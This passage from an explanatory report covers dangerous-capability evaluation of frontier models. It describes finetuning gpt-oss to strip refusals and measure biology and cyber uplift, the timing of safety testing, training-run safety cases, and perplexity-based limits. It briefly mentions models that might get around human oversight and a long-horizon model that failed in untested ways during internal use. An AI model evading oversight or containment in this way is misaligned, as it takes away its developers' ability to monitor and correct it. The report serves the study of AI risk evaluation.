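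In biology, the training raised scores substantially on many tests. The largest gain came on questions about creating biological threats, on which the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Some of the improvement across the biology tests came from greater ability, but much of it came from removing refusals and web browsing. The model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols.

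In cybersecurity, the gain on professional-level challenges was small enough to be noise. On five simulated networks that require a longer sequence of steps, every model tested scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that the original model never refused these tasks and that browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working as an agent, such as giving up too early, which the model's earlier training was already meant to correct. The researchers also tried imitating successful solutions and choosing among several possible actions, but no method added more than four points.

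Making more attempts could help an attacker further. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated the pass@k curve and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system the failed ones could expose the attacker.

OpenAI judged the finetuned gpt-oss mainly by comparing it with o3, which it had already placed below its High threshold. The finetuned model did worse than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point, and did about as well as o3 on average in external biology tests. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity wherever the scores differed. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the finetuned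 model did not reach High in either field.

This comparison avoids converting a benchmark score directly into a level of danger, but it depends on the tests tracking dangerous ability, and many of them were harmless substitutes for the real tasks. Wallace and colleagues also compared the finetuned gpt-oss with other open models. It did somewhat better, but the other models had received no such finetuning, so the comparison probably overstates how much the release added to what attackers could already do.

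Even this method gives an upper estimate only if attackers can do no better than OpenAI's researchers did. Wallace and colleagues list ways to do better, including larger training sets, more elaborate agent programs and additional pretraining on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Restoring that material might not help quickly, judging by one comparison with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biological training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the researchers removed its refusals, o4-mini did about as well in biology as gpt-oss.

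The small gains in cybersecurity are consistent with METR's finding that further elicitation adds less once a model has been competently trained as an agent. They are weak evidence of how much a base model could gain, because gpt-oss had gone through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment.

### When developers have to test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies at leading companies, reports that testing typically takes place during training, before deployment and after deployment.

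Legal duties focus more on models already in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California law and the EU AI Act, applies its assessment process to models the company has deployed externally and to some internal uses, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and must revise a report if post-training changes what a model can do. Passing a safety evaluation before post-training would therefore no longer be enough if later training made the model more capable.

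OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues for stricter rules on the training process, under which developers would have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

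IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could stop the run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model. They focus on training models to behave well, containing them and monitoring them. The argument therefore depends less on showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but containment must still withstand any abilities the model gains during the run.

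Repeated testing can reduce the margin needed. If post-training adds 26 points at a steady rate and the developer tests ten times during it, the margin at each test needs to cover only about 3 points of gain from further training, plus the other terms. This works only if the developer can stop the run and abilities don't appear suddenly between tests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* applies similar reasoning to released models. If post-training or agent programs might improve radically, a developer can forecast the improvements and keep applying the best elicitation to see whether the forecast holds. But nobody can recall the copies of a model with public weights if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

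OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November 2026 the company tested models and safeguards at three stages (research, internal use and external release) and required a safety review before each move to the next. The later stages matter because a model can fail in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests do not capture, as happened when OpenAI gave employees limited access to a model trained for very long tasks (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI paused access and built new tests before restoring it. Adding a margin to the scores from the old tests would not have helped, because those tests did not measure the behaviour that went wrong.

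### Limits based on pretraining

One recent proposal would base a safety limit partly on a measurement of the base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He gives the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's internal code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

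Perplexity has some advantages as an early warning because developers can measure it without post-training, before a model becomes useful as an agent, and regardless of whether the model is willing to answer. But it can miss very large later gains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated the two models as almost equally capable.

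Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at length raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, and that developers use different training and test data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. It also says that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before their models cross such a limit. A perplexity limit could reasonably determine when companies must provide that proof, but a model within the limit may still become dangerous after post-training.
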